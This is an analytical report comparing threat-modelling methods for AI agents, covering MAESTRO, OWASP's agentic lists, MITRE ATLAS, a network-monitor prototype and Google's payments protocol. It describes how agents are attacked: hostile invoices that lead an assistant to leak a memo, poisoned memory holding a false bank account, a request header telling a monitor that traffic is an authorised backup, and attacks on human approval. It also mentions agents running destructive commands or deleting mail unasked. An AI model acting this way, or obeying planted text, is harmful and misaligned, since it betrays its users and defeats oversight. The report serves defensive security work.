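A fair test would have two groups of analysts examine the same agent, each using a different method, and compare their findings with a third party's list. It would also need to check whether people use the longer lists, since Scandariato and colleagues' students overlooked most of theirs. The original MAESTRO has 50 entries, and the playbook adds four properties to consider at each of seven layers, or 28 more questions. These extra prompts give analysts more chances to notice an attack, but analysts may also skip more of them.

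### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance released a draft of *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review on 22 June 2026. According to its summary, the draft increases the number of layers from seven to ten, in three operational domains that match the Alliance's reference architecture for AI agents. Some layers cut across the others and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. Together they enforce what the Alliance calls a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls over what agents may do.

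The summary describes a compromised agent as an insider threat with legitimate credentials that works at machine speed, which is close to Bishop Fox's advice. It also puts more weight on identity. The first version places attacks on an agent's identity in layer 7, but excessive permissions end up in layer 4 or layer 6 depending on who classifies them. A layer for identity could settle where they belong. Ten layers would also create 45 pairs to check for cross-layer threats, up from 21, so the revision will need a better way of searching for those threats than Huang's original post offered.

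The draft was still marked as open for peer review on 21 September 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The playbook, Bishop Fox's guide and both analyses of A2A use the seven-layer version, so updating them to match the draft would mean reassigning their threats.

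## OWASP's and MITRE's threat catalogues, and a scoring of sixteen frameworks

A threat catalogue is a fixed list of threats, with no procedure for finding where in a system they apply. STRIDE and MAESTRO each provide one, in which the analyst draws the system or divides it into layers, then checks every part. An analyst who reads "memory poisoning" in a catalogue has to work out for herself that the finance manager's assistant takes notes from incoming mail, and that a false note could redirect a payment.

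Catalogues are still worth having, since someone who has never heard of memory poisoning is unlikely to think of it when looking at a data store in a diagram. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the software consultancy's short assessment of that catalogue, adds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. However, working through a long catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise.

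### OWASP's three lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, first published in 2023, mostly concerns programs that take in text and return text. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection first and also covers leaks of confidential information, poisoned data and careless handling of a model's output. Most of the risks that are new with agents fall under a single entry, "excessive agency", which is about developers who give a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

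In February 2025, OWASP published a separate list of 15 threats to agents, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Four are close to STRIDE categories: identity spoofing, repudiation, privilege compromise, and resource overload, which is a form of denial of service. Another four concern the agent's information and goals: memory poisoning, goal manipulation, deceptive behaviour, and "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent stores an invented fact and later relies on it. The remaining seven are tool misuse, unexpected code execution, poisoned messages between agents, rogue agents, human attacks on groups of agents, floods of requests that wear out human reviewers, and manipulation of users who trust the agent. Prompt injection has no entry of its own, although attackers can use it to carry out several of the listed threats.

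OWASP arranges the 15 threats under six questions about the system, such as whether the agent uses stored memory or tools. These questions give the analyst the start of a procedure. If the agent uses stored memory, she knows to consider poisoning, but she still needs a diagram to see which messages can reach the memory.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) pairs the list's entries with examples. Its example of tool misuse is Amazon's Q coding assistant, which ran destructive commands after a malicious extension switched on automatic approval of all its tools. The table applies the ten entries to the e-mail assistant.

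| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | In the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do | The hostile invoice |
| 2. Tool misuse | A manipulated agent misuses tools it may legitimately use | The same attack: the assistant searches for the memo and sends it |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker benefits from the agent's access | The same attack: the search runs with the manager's credentials |
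| 4. Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in or other component is malicious | A bad update to the search service |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | Only if the assistant can run code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False data affects later behaviour | The supplier's false bank account |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | Only if it deals with other agents |
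| 8. Cascading failures | One compromised agent affects those that rely on it | Only if other agents rely on it |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve a risky action because the agent sounds confident | The assistant describes the message to the rival bidder as routine, and the manager approves it |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent pursues the wrong goal | It deletes old mail to save storage, with no attacker involved |

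The first three rows describe one attack, so this list double-counts much as MAESTRO's layers do. Row 9 is more valuable because it leads the analyst to consider how an attacker might get past the manager's approval, which the earlier analysis proposed for messages to new addresses. That approval is a weak control if she sees only the assistant's own account of what it is about to send.

The Top 10 is shorter, but it has no separate entries for repudiation or resource overload, so a team that replaced STRIDE with it would lose two familiar headings.

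### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques into tactics, which are the attacker's purposes at each step. The 2026.07 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are "AI Model Access", which ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to ordinary use of a product that contains it, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers preparation such as training a substitute model.

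MITRE ATLAS at first focused on attacks against the model itself, but it has grown quickly to include agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0, from October 2025, added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate entries for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread, and "Modify AI Agent Configuration", according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 56 for November 2025, and mentions further agent techniques in February 2026. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, more recently counted 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

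ATLAS lists techniques whether or not attackers are known to have used them, and MITRE grades the evidence for each one. "Feasible" means that the technique worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. The grades can look odd. Reading a company's technical blog to prepare an attack is only "feasible", while acquiring publicly available models and data is "realized". MITRE also labels techniques by the type of system they concern, but the "Agentic AI" label is broad enough to include acquiring public datasets, which also has the labels for predictive and generative AI.

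For the hostile invoice, ATLAS gives a fuller description than ATT&CK because it has techniques for indirect prompt injection and for sending data out through an agent's tools. Its tactics also help to distinguish the rival bidder from the fraudster, whom MAESTRO's layers placed in the same mailbox and model. After the injection, the rival moves on to exfiltration, while the fraudster needs persistence, through the poisoned memory, and then impact, a tactic that includes altering a business process so that it still looks normal.

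MITRE itself uses the catalogue in such procedures. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence of steps, looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks at once. A May report by MITRE (2026) describes code for replaying attacks against AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. Both help a team test or defend a system against attacks already described, but not discover new ones.

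### Sixteen frameworks against 193 items

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study that tries to measure the coverage of such documents, meaning the share of a reference list of threats that each one names or addresses. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, an organisation whose non-profit status is pending, in response to a request for information from NIST, the American standards institute.

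The reference list came largely from a language model. The researchers assembled an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, then had the model go through it and propose threats. The model had to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single, stateless AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One reviewer, who held an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, checked whether they were plausible, distinct and within scope, and the team revised or removed those that were not.

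The final list has 193 items in nine categories. Most items group several threats. For example, the item on what approval screens hide from their users contains six.

The researchers scored each framework on every item, giving 1 for minimal or no guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure. An item counts as covered if it scores 2 or 3. The study doesn't identify who did the scoring or report any test of whether two scorers would agree.

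The table shows eight of the sixteen results. Where the study does not state the share of items that scored 3, the table gives a figure calculated from the study's other counts.

| Framework | Kind of document | Items covered | Items scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Threat lists, modelling guide and controls for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's digital and AI office | Checks and recommended tools for each stage of a project | 62.2% | 4.7% |
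| ATFAA-SHIELD | Nine agent threats and six groups of defences | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | General good practice for AI security | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risk management, with a companion list of attacks | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| GAO, the US Congress's audit office | Questions for auditors | 40.9% | 0% |
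| US Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | Worksheets on responsible AI | 6.2% | 0% |

OWASP ranks first on both measures, although most of its coverage is partial, with 98 of the 126 items it covers scoring only 2. It leads the next two frameworks because 28 of its items scored 3, compared with 9 and 6 of theirs. ATLAS ranks fourth by coverage and second by specific countermeasures.

The worst-covered category is non-determinism, meaning threats that arise because an agent may behave differently each time. Its average score is 1.231, on a scale that starts at 1. Data leakage (1.340) and exploitation of trust between agents (1.369) come next. Five items scored 1 in all sixteen frameworks. Three of them concern two specialised planning algorithms, and a fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all heading that no document could address very specifically.

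The claim in the study's abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category cannot be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover most of at least one category. OWASP also averages 2.16 on identity and provenance. If *p* is the share of items in that category scoring 2 or 3, the average is at most 1 + 2*p*, so *p* must be at least 58%.

The sixteen frameworks did not include STRIDE, PASTA or attack trees. MAESTRO was not scored separately, but it contributed to two of the scores. It is part of OWASP's suite and the basis of Habler and colleagues' A2A analysis, which the study scores as Cisco's A2A Scanner. That analysis covers 28 items, or 14.5%, because it deals with a single protocol. ATLAS was scored separately, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 edition, which came out before the agent techniques were added that October. The current edition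 would probably score higher.

The study offers no evidence on whether agent-specific methods find more threats than conventional ones. Most of the sixteen frameworks it scores are guides to governance or security controls, and hardly any are threat modelling methods.

### Coverage and discovery

A framework can easily score a 2, which is one reason OWASP's 65.3% doesn't show that a team using its documents will find about two thirds of the threats to its agents. The GAO framework dates from 2021, before companies deployed agents of this kind, and Nguyen and colleagues write that it has no specific technical controls. It still covers 40.9% of the items, because general duties such as keeping records and supervising the system touch on many threats. ENISA's framework covers just over half the list, although Nguyen and colleagues also find that it has no guidance on prompt injection or on trust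 between agents.

Even a score of 3 does not guarantee that a countermeasure works. The A2A analysis received its only 3 for the security of Agent Cards, yet a malicious instruction in plain English would pass nearly all of its defences for those cards.

The choice of items affects the ranking too. All 193 items have equal weight and only 7 concern injection, so a framework that ignored injection completely would lose at most 3.6 percentage points. Non-determinism has 34 items, worth 17.6 points. The researchers also told the model to leave out threats that NIST's publications already covered, then scored NIST's framework on what remained. Its score of 48.7% therefore probably understates how well it covers AI threats in general.

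The larger difficulty is that analysts may not notice a listed threat in their own system. Scandariato and colleagues' student teams found, on average, only 36% of the applicable threats on their checklists. If an analyst made equally poor use of OWASP's documents, she would find 0.653 × 0.36, or about 24%, of the 193 items. With a shorter list that had 45% coverage, she would find 27% if she noticed 60% of the threats on it. The 60% is invented, but the example shows how a list with lower coverage could lead to more discoveries. Analysts can also find threats that are on no list, by following data through a diagram or thinking about what an attacker wants, and the coverage score doesn't include these.

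A team that plans to rely on one document can use the scores by category to judge where it may need another. OWASP's suite is strong on memory poisoning, with an average of 2.12, whereas the best framework for data leakage averages only 1.71. Small differences, such as the two points between ATLAS and ENISA, are hard to take seriously because the scorers are unnamed and the meaning of a 2 is loose. The distinction between naming a threat and finding it will also matter in a later company study that uses an OWASP list as its benchmark.

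### How many listed threats have worked against agents?

A reference list can also contain attacks that nobody has tried. Nguyen and colleagues state that their items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities in any product. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, compares the known threats with the experimental evidence. It draws on 66 studies to sort the threats into 32 families, then examines 22 studies that attacked agents in experiments and published at least some of their code, prompts or data.

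The survey gives no figure for how many of the 32 families researchers have demonstrated. The evidence it covers is concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, and only six tested groups of agents, which are the main subject of the 193-item list.

Several entries in OWASP's Top 10 have good experimental support. AgentDojo, a set of simulated e-mail, banking and travel tasks, has 629 test cases in which data returned by a tool contains hostile instructions. AgentPoison planted false content in agents' memories and knowledge bases. There is also some evidence on communication between agents, from a study in which an attacker intercepted their messages and changed what the group did.

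None of the demonstrated threats that Baek and colleagues list for the 22 studies is an attempt to fool the person who approves an agent's actions. The manager's approval is therefore an important defence for the e-mail assistant, but there is little evidence that it works. Other researchers may have tested such attacks. The survey left out studies that published no materials, and Baek and colleagues limit their conclusions to the studies they selected.

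"Demonstrated" can also mean several things. Baek and colleagues distinguish a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's plan or chosen action, and a verified effect on the outside system. With the hostile invoice, the model might repeat the supplier's instruction in its summary, the assistant might decide to search for the memo, or the memo might leave the company. Papers often report all three as an "attack success rate". AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's task was carried out in the simulated environment, which is similar to checking whether the memo was stolen. The study of intercepted messages also reports a real result, but in one of its tests success meant only that the agents changed their answers to multiple-choice questions in a prescribed way.

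The fraudster's attack also depends on the false bank account staying in memory until the next payment. An experiment that ends as soon as the agent accepts the false account would show only that the first half of the fraud works. Baek and colleagues single out AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks over long interactions, because it plants a malicious memory in one phase and tests its effect in a later one.

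There is less evidence about defences. Seven of the 22 studies tested one, and Baek and colleagues caution that this count shows only that the experiments took place. It does not show that the defences would hold against an attacker who knew about them and adapted. A team can use the catalogues to find a plausible threat and, for some entries, an experiment in which the attack succeeded, but the team will often have to test its chosen countermeasure itself.

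## A network-monitoring agent: an early test of MAESTRO on a working prototype

Few early accounts of MAESTRO include an attack on a running system. *Securing Agentic AI*, a paper from Texas Tech University (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025), is an exception. The researchers built an agent that monitors a computer network, mapped ten threats to MAESTRO's layers and carried out two of them. They posted the paper in August 2025, six months after Huang introduced MAESTRO, while an IEEE journal was reviewing it.

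They also argue that STRIDE and PASTA are inadequate for agents because both methods treat a system as fixed and cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use. Their two attacks are a way to check that claim.

### The agent and its memory

The agent has seven modules. The first records packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The second tracks delay, bandwidth and similar measures, and the third looks for signs of attack, such as somebody guessing passwords. The fourth uses a language model to interpret the findings in light of past events, explain what may be wrong, and suggest or carry out a response. The other three write logs and reports, pass messages between the agent and its users, and run a dashboard on which an administrator can override the agent's decisions.

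When the agent detects something unusual, it records traffic for a limited time and analyses the recording. A tuning module sets the recording time based on history.json, a file of past attacks. With a normal history, or none, it might set 34 seconds. If the file contains many severe attacks, it sets a longer time.

Zambare and colleagues assigned these parts to MAESTRO's seven layers. They put the language model in layer 1, the pipelines that collect and filter measurements in layer 2, and the logic that decides which module to run in layer 3. Layer 4 contains the web server and the software containers in which everything runs, and layer 5 contains the logs, metrics and dashboard. Login checks, access controls and audit records are in layer 6, and administrators and outside agents are in layer 7. This description omits the history file, although one of the two attacks depends on it.

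### Ten threats and their scores

Huang's post gave no working method for ranking threats, so Zambare and colleagues used a formula of their own:

R = P × I × E

P is the likelihood of the attack, I is its impact, and E is its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could carry it out given the access and skill required. Each is scored low (1), medium (2) or high (3), so the risk score R runs from 1 to 27.

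| Threat | Example in the study | Main layer | P × I × E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction manipulation | A planted log entry changes the threshold for raising an alarm | 7 or 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| 2. Goal manipulation | The agent comes to favour performance over security | 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| 3. Chain-of-thought manipulation | The agent takes an attack for a normal backup | 1 | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
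| 4. Memory and context manipulation | An altered alert history makes the agent miss a repeated attack | 1 or 3 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| 5. Critical system interaction | A false trigger causes a harmful firewall update | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| 6. Planning and reasoning exploitation | An attacker disguises a flood of traffic as load balancing | 3 | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| 7. Resource exhaustion | A flood of logs uses up the amount of text the model can take in | 4 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
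| 8. Knowledge base poisoning | False information about threats causes wrong classifications | 2 | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| 9. Supply chain compromise | A tainted plug-in leaks confidential data | 6 or 2 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| 10. Multi-agent exploitation | Poisoned shared memory misleads another agent | 7 or 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |

Zambare and colleagues rated knowledge base poisoning high for likelihood and impact but low for exploitability, giving a score of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, the joint lowest in the table. Raising exploitability to medium would double the score to 18, and raising it to high would bring the score to 27, equal to that of resource exhaustion. Changing a single rating can therefore move a threat from the bottom of the list to the top. Likelihood and exploitability also overlap, because attackers are more likely to try something easy.

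Where the table gives two layers, the first comes from the study's map of threats to layers and the second from its risk table. The two sources give different main layers for four of the ten threats. Huang and his co-authors had the same difficulty with the A2A protocol. The study presents the ten threats before it introduces the layers, which suggests the researchers used MAESTRO mainly to classify threats they had already identified.

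### Flooding the monitor

The first attack tested resource exhaustion, the threat with the highest score. Zambare and colleagues sent the agent recorded traffic from GoldenEye, a tool for overwhelming web servers with requests. They replayed the recording five times at 10,000 packets per second and logged the computer's processor and memory use every second.

Before the attack, the agent updated its dashboard every 7 to 8 seconds. During the attack, the longest gap was more than 13 seconds, a little under twice the normal interval. Elsewhere, the paper gives the normal interval as 5 to 6 seconds. One passage also describes the delay as increasing about 13 times, which would mean gaps of a minute and a half, but "13 times" looks like a slip for 13 seconds. The limitations section calls the test an ICMP flood, which is a different kind of attack from GoldenEye's web requests.

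The agent slowed down, but a console log printed with the test shows it still detecting an anomaly and starting a 32-second recording. Zambare and colleagues do not report that the delay made it miss an attack, the failure that would matter most to a monitor's owner. If the replay program ran on the same machine as the agent, it would account for some of the slowdown.

### Planting false attacks in the history

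For the second attack, Zambare and colleagues inserted 20 false entries describing severe attacks into history.json. The tuning module then treated the network as being in great danger and chose much longer recordings. The detection modules needed more time, processing power and memory to handle the larger files. The paper gives 34 seconds as an example of a normal recording but no figure for the longer ones, so the size of the effect is unclear.

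This is a cross-layer threat, because false data in layer 2 changed a decision in layer 3, which then used up the computing resources of layer 4. Zambare and colleagues present the chain as confirmation of MAESTRO's approach. But neither of their tables lists layer 4 among the layers that knowledge base poisoning could affect, and they discovered that effect by running the attack.

The researchers call the attack low in effort and high in impact, which seems inconsistent with an exploitability score of 1. The low score would make sense if it reflected the difficulty of getting access to the file. They edited their own file by hand, so the test shows what happens once somebody can write to it, but not whether an outsider could. The attack also may not belong under knowledge base poisoning. "Memory and context manipulation" seems a better description of a falsified attack history, and that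 threat has a score of 12.

It isn't clear that the language model played any part. Zambare and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agent's decisions follow simple predefined rules. *NetMoniAI* (Zambare, Thanikella and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar monitor from the same group, in which a component in a low-level service layer, separate from the model, adjusts recording times. If the prototype works the same way, an ordinary program with a rule such as "record for longer after severe attacks" would be just as vulnerable.

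### Defences on paper

Zambare and colleagues propose at least one defence for every layer but test none. For the history file, the most relevant defences are isolating the agent's memory, checking its plans before it acts on them, and returning to an earlier safe state when something looks wrong. They also recommend tamper-proof logs. For the flood, they suggest limiting request rates and prioritising the most important measurements when the agent is busy.

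Some of these defences fit the attacks better than others. Limiting requests to the agent's programming interface would do little against the flood, because the hostile traffic arrives through the module that records packets. Giving priority to important measurements is more promising. For the second attack, a fixed maximum recording time would be easy to add. If the tuning module could choose no more than, say, 60 seconds, the recording time would stay below double the normal 34 seconds, whether there were 20 false entries or 2,000.

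### Would STRIDE have found the two attacks?

In STRIDE's terms, the first attack is denial of service. A data-flow diagram of the agent would show traffic flowing from the network into the recording module, and STRIDE's standard mapping lists denial of service as a threat to both. Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege* (2009), a card game for teaching teams to use STRIDE, has a card for an attacker who makes a server unusable without logging in, until the attack stops. An analyst could use that card to identify the attack with little need to know that the server contained a language model.

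The second attack is tampering with a data store. Another card in the deck describes it almost exactly: "An attacker can write to a data store your code relies on". In *Elevation of Privilege*, a commentary on the cards, Shostack (2014) recommends restricting who may write to the store. For the related threat of someone editing logs unnoticed, he suggests linking the entries cryptographically so that any change shows.

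An analyst would find this threat only if the diagram included the history file. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's conventional method, tells analysts to check that they have noted every file the program touches. Once the file is on the diagram, tampering is one of the standard threats to consider. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, since attackers may flood or alter a log to hide what they did.

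STRIDE would be less help with the rest of the chain. The analyst would note that someone could falsify the history, and separately that someone could overload the detection modules, but STRIDE's categories wouldn't lead her to connect the two. Hernan and colleagues even advise against dwelling too much on follow-on consequences. Looking for such connections is part of MAESTRO, so this example is the strongest support for it in the study. But an analyst could also find the connection by following the arrows on the diagram from the history file to the tuning module, and from there to the recordings and the detection modules.

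Network-security researchers knew about similar attacks long before there were agents. Paxson (1997), in a paper on a network monitor called Bro, sorted attacks on monitors into overload, crash and subterfuge (misleading the monitor about what is happening). His overload attacks included driving up the rate at which the monitor logs or records, which is close to what the false history entries achieved. He thought this would be difficult because an attacker might not know which events trigger logging. Bro also reported how many packets it had dropped, so its operators could tell when it was falling behind. *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, a set of slides from 2003, adds another attack, which is to discredit a monitor by making it raise huge numbers of false alarms.

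That last attack suggests a more worrying version of the poisoned history. If the agent adds each attack it detects to history.json, an outsider could stage 20 noisy but harmless attacks and let the agent write the entries. Restricting access to the file would not help, because the agent is supposed to write to it. This resembles the case of the e-mail assistant that saves a false bank account for a supplier, and is closer to what makes agents' memories dangerous. Even so, Microsoft's deck has a card for outsiders who get unchecked data into a log without proper authentication.

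Zambare and colleagues did not run a STRIDE analysis of their prototype, so they have no conventional findings to compare with their ten threats. Their experiments show that two of the ten can harm a working agent, but not that MAESTRO finds threats that STRIDE misses, since both tested threats clearly fit STRIDE categories.

The paper's other support for the claim is weak. It relies partly on Selin's 2019 evaluation of threat-modelling methods, which predates agents built on modern language models. It also cites a 2021 cloud-security paper by Talla and colleagues as evidence of MAESTRO's effectiveness, but that paper was published about four years before MAESTRO existed.

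### The threats they did not try

Several of the untested threats would have made a better test of MAESTRO. Chain-of-thought manipulation and planning exploitation both scored 18, twice the score of knowledge base poisoning, and both involve misleading the model about the traffic it sees. This is a form of what Paxson called subterfuge, but a language model may allow a new way of doing it.

For example, an attacker could use a web request's header to tell any automated monitor that the traffic is part of an authorised backup. The researchers could then replay the attack with and without this message and count how often the model classified it as harmless. STRIDE would describe this kind of attack as poorly as it described the hostile invoice.

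The sentence would also have to reach the model. Zambare and colleagues' *NetMoniAI* describes a similar monitor, in which a program first converts the packets into a table of features. If that table contained only numbers, such as packet sizes and counts, it could not carry an instruction, but a column for the text of web requests could. An analyst could check what the model receives by labelling the arrow into it on an ordinary data-flow diagram.

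## The Agent Payments Protocol: 48 threats and a direct comparison with STRIDE

Zambare and colleagues had no STRIDE analysis to compare with their MAESTRO one, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) applies both methods to Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to the protocol, then counted how many of them a STRIDE tool produced from a description of the same system.

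### What the protocol signs

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets an AI agent shop and pay on a person's behalf. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase. The merchant provides the checkout and completes the sale. The credential provider releases a means of payment for that one purchase, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The trusted surface is a screen where the user sees and approves what the agent is about to do. It must not use a language model, though the shopping agent normally does.

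A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate covers the goods and the payment mandate covers the payment. Both include a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the checkout. A dishonest agent therefore can't apply the user's approval for one cart to another.

If the user is present, they approve the final cart and price, and the resulting mandates are "closed". If the user wants the agent to act alone, they sign "open" mandates in advance, with limits such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. When the agent finds something to buy, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

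All of this protects the transaction only from the moment of signing. Before then, the shopping agent creates the mandate from the user's request, product listings, messages from the merchant's agent and tool results, none of which are signed. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If a product listing misleads the agent, the mandate can have a valid signature and the wrong contents, and every later check will pass. With the hostile invoice, too, all the e-mail system's controls worked as designed.

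Google's designers treated the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so AP2 uses tamper-evident mandates. These stop an agent from altering an authorisation, but offer much less protection when someone misleads the agent before the authorisation exists.

### Adding an attacker to MAESTRO

MAESTRO's layers show where a threat occurs but not who is behind it. Aviv and colleagues fill that gap by describing each threat as a combination of five elements:

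- **Actor**: who attacks. There are four: a user, a merchant, a developer or operator, and an outside attacker.
- **Surface**: where the attack takes effect. Seven of the eleven surfaces are components, such as the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the registry where agents find one another. Two are channels, one for A2A messages and one for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. The last two are the signed records and outside information such as product catalogues.
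- **Capability**: what the attacker can do or knows. Fourteen of the eighteen capabilities are kinds of access, such as holding a signing key or running a tool server. Four are kinds of knowledge, such as which language model an agent uses. Knowledge makes an attack easier but is never enough for one.
- **Architecture**: which of five ways of deploying AP2 the threat applies to.
- **Goal**: which of six aims the attacker has.

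In this scheme, only actors have intentions, so a compromised shopping agent is a surface and the attacker is whoever compromised it. The public MAESTRO playbook instead lists compromised agents among the attackers. In the e-mail example, the goal element would also give the rival bidder and the fraudster separate entries.

The architectures matter because AP2 leaves many decisions to the companies that use it. In the simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent and neither uses a tool server. A second gives each side its own tool server, and a third splits each side's work among several agents. In a marketplace, many sellers are hidden behind a single visible merchant. In the last, the buyer's and merchant's agents share a tool server, so one malicious server can influence both sides of a sale. Aviv and colleagues count a deployment as a separate architecture only if it has at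 least one threat that the others lack.

A STRIDE analyst could get a similar result by drawing five data-flow diagrams, since a shared server would appear as one circle with arrows from both sides. But the standard method calls for only one diagram, and a team that modelled only the simplest version would miss every threat involving tool servers.

The five elements are better for describing threats than for finding them, because they allow 4 × 11 × 18 × 5 × 6 = 23,760 combinations, far too many for anyone to go through. Aviv and colleagues say they identified the threats using MAESTRO's seven layers, but they don't describe the steps. They also divided each transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes, and neither the phases nor the architectures came from MAESTRO. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the 48 threats came from the layers and how many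 from a close study of the protocol.

### Six goals and five families

The table gives the six goals, with the STRIDE category that seems closest to each.

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker achieves | Closest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | Money moves without a valid authorisation | Spoofing or elevation of privilege |
| Mandate-content manipulation | A valid signature covers terms the user did not intend | Tampering, but the fit is poor |
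| Authorisation-scope inflation | A genuine authorisation pays for more than it should, for example by being used twice | Elevation of privilege |
| Confidentiality breach | Private purchase or payment details leak | Information disclosure |
| Repudiation | Somebody denies a transaction that they authorised | Repudiation |
| Denial of authorised payment | A legitimate purchase fails | Denial of service |

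Five of the six goals would be familiar to a STRIDE analyst. The exception is mandate-content manipulation, where the listing is exactly what the merchant wrote and the mandate is exactly what the agent signed, so no one has tampered with either.

Aviv and colleagues then sorted the 48 threats into five families according to what each attack corrupts:

1. Semantic manipulation (10 threats) corrupts the information from which an agent writes a mandate. Hostile text in a product listing is one example.
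2. Authority spoofing (9) makes a signature or decision appear to come from the wrong party, for example after the theft of a signing key.
3. Supply-chain and trust-root subversion (13) leads a participant to run or trust something illegitimate, such as a malicious tool server or a forged Agent Card.
4. State-binding failures (9) break the connection between what the user authorised and what happens. An attacker might replay an old mandate, for instance.
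5. Accountability failures (7) leave gaps in the evidence, as when a marketplace's name hides the seller who set the price.

Aviv and colleagues organised the catalogue by the part of AP2 that fails and used MAESTRO's layers only as labels. Each threat goes in the family where the protocol's guarantees first break. For example, a poisoned result from a shared tool server can mislead one agent and leak the other's data, but it counts once, as semantic manipulation. For counting threats, this rule improves on Huang and Habler's analysis of A2A, which entered one attack under three layers.

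Much of the list would apply to a payment system with no language model. Stolen keys, compromised software builds, replayed authorisations and ageing cryptography are old problems. Agents make the most difference in the semantic manipulation family, which contains about a fifth of the threats.

### Scoring the poisoned context

Aviv and colleagues scored each threat with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). They used version 0.5, which OWASP published as a draft for comment. Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, is one of its lead authors. The score combines two numbers, each from 0 to 10. One is the base score from CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. The other is the sum of scores for ten properties of agents, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

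AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

Pre-signing context poisoning means feeding an agent misleading or hostile content before it writes a mandate. Its CVSS score is 8.3, because an outsider can attempt it over the internet without special access and can seriously alter a transaction. Five agent properties, including autonomy, tool use and memory, score 0.5 each. Four others score 1 each: unpredictability, planning, context awareness, and the difficulty of seeing why the model did something. Self-modification scores 0. The agent score is 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 6.5.

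The maturity factor is 0.97 because researchers have demonstrated the attack but nobody has reported it against a live AP2 system. The mitigation factor is 1 because the scoring assumes no defences.

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.2

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High. Eight of the 48 threats reach that band in at least one architecture, and none is Critical.

OWASP describes the agent properties as "amplification" factors, but averaging them with the CVSS score often produces a lower score. Here the result is more than a point below the original 8.3. OWASP's later version 0.8 describes technical severity as a baseline that an agent's capabilities raise, which fits the idea of amplification better.

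The formula also gives higher scores to agent-specific threats. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agent properties would get 10 / 2 × 0.97 = 4.9, a Medium score. Replaying a mandate has a CVSS score of 8.9, higher than that of context poisoning, but fewer agent properties apply to it. Its final score is 6.3 in the simplest architecture and 6.7 when several agents can reuse the mandate at once. A company that fixed only the High threats would not address the replay attack, even though it could cost just as much money.

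Context poisoning scores just above the Medium range. If a rater lowered one property from 1 to 0.5, the total would fall to 14.3 and the score to 6.9, which is Medium.

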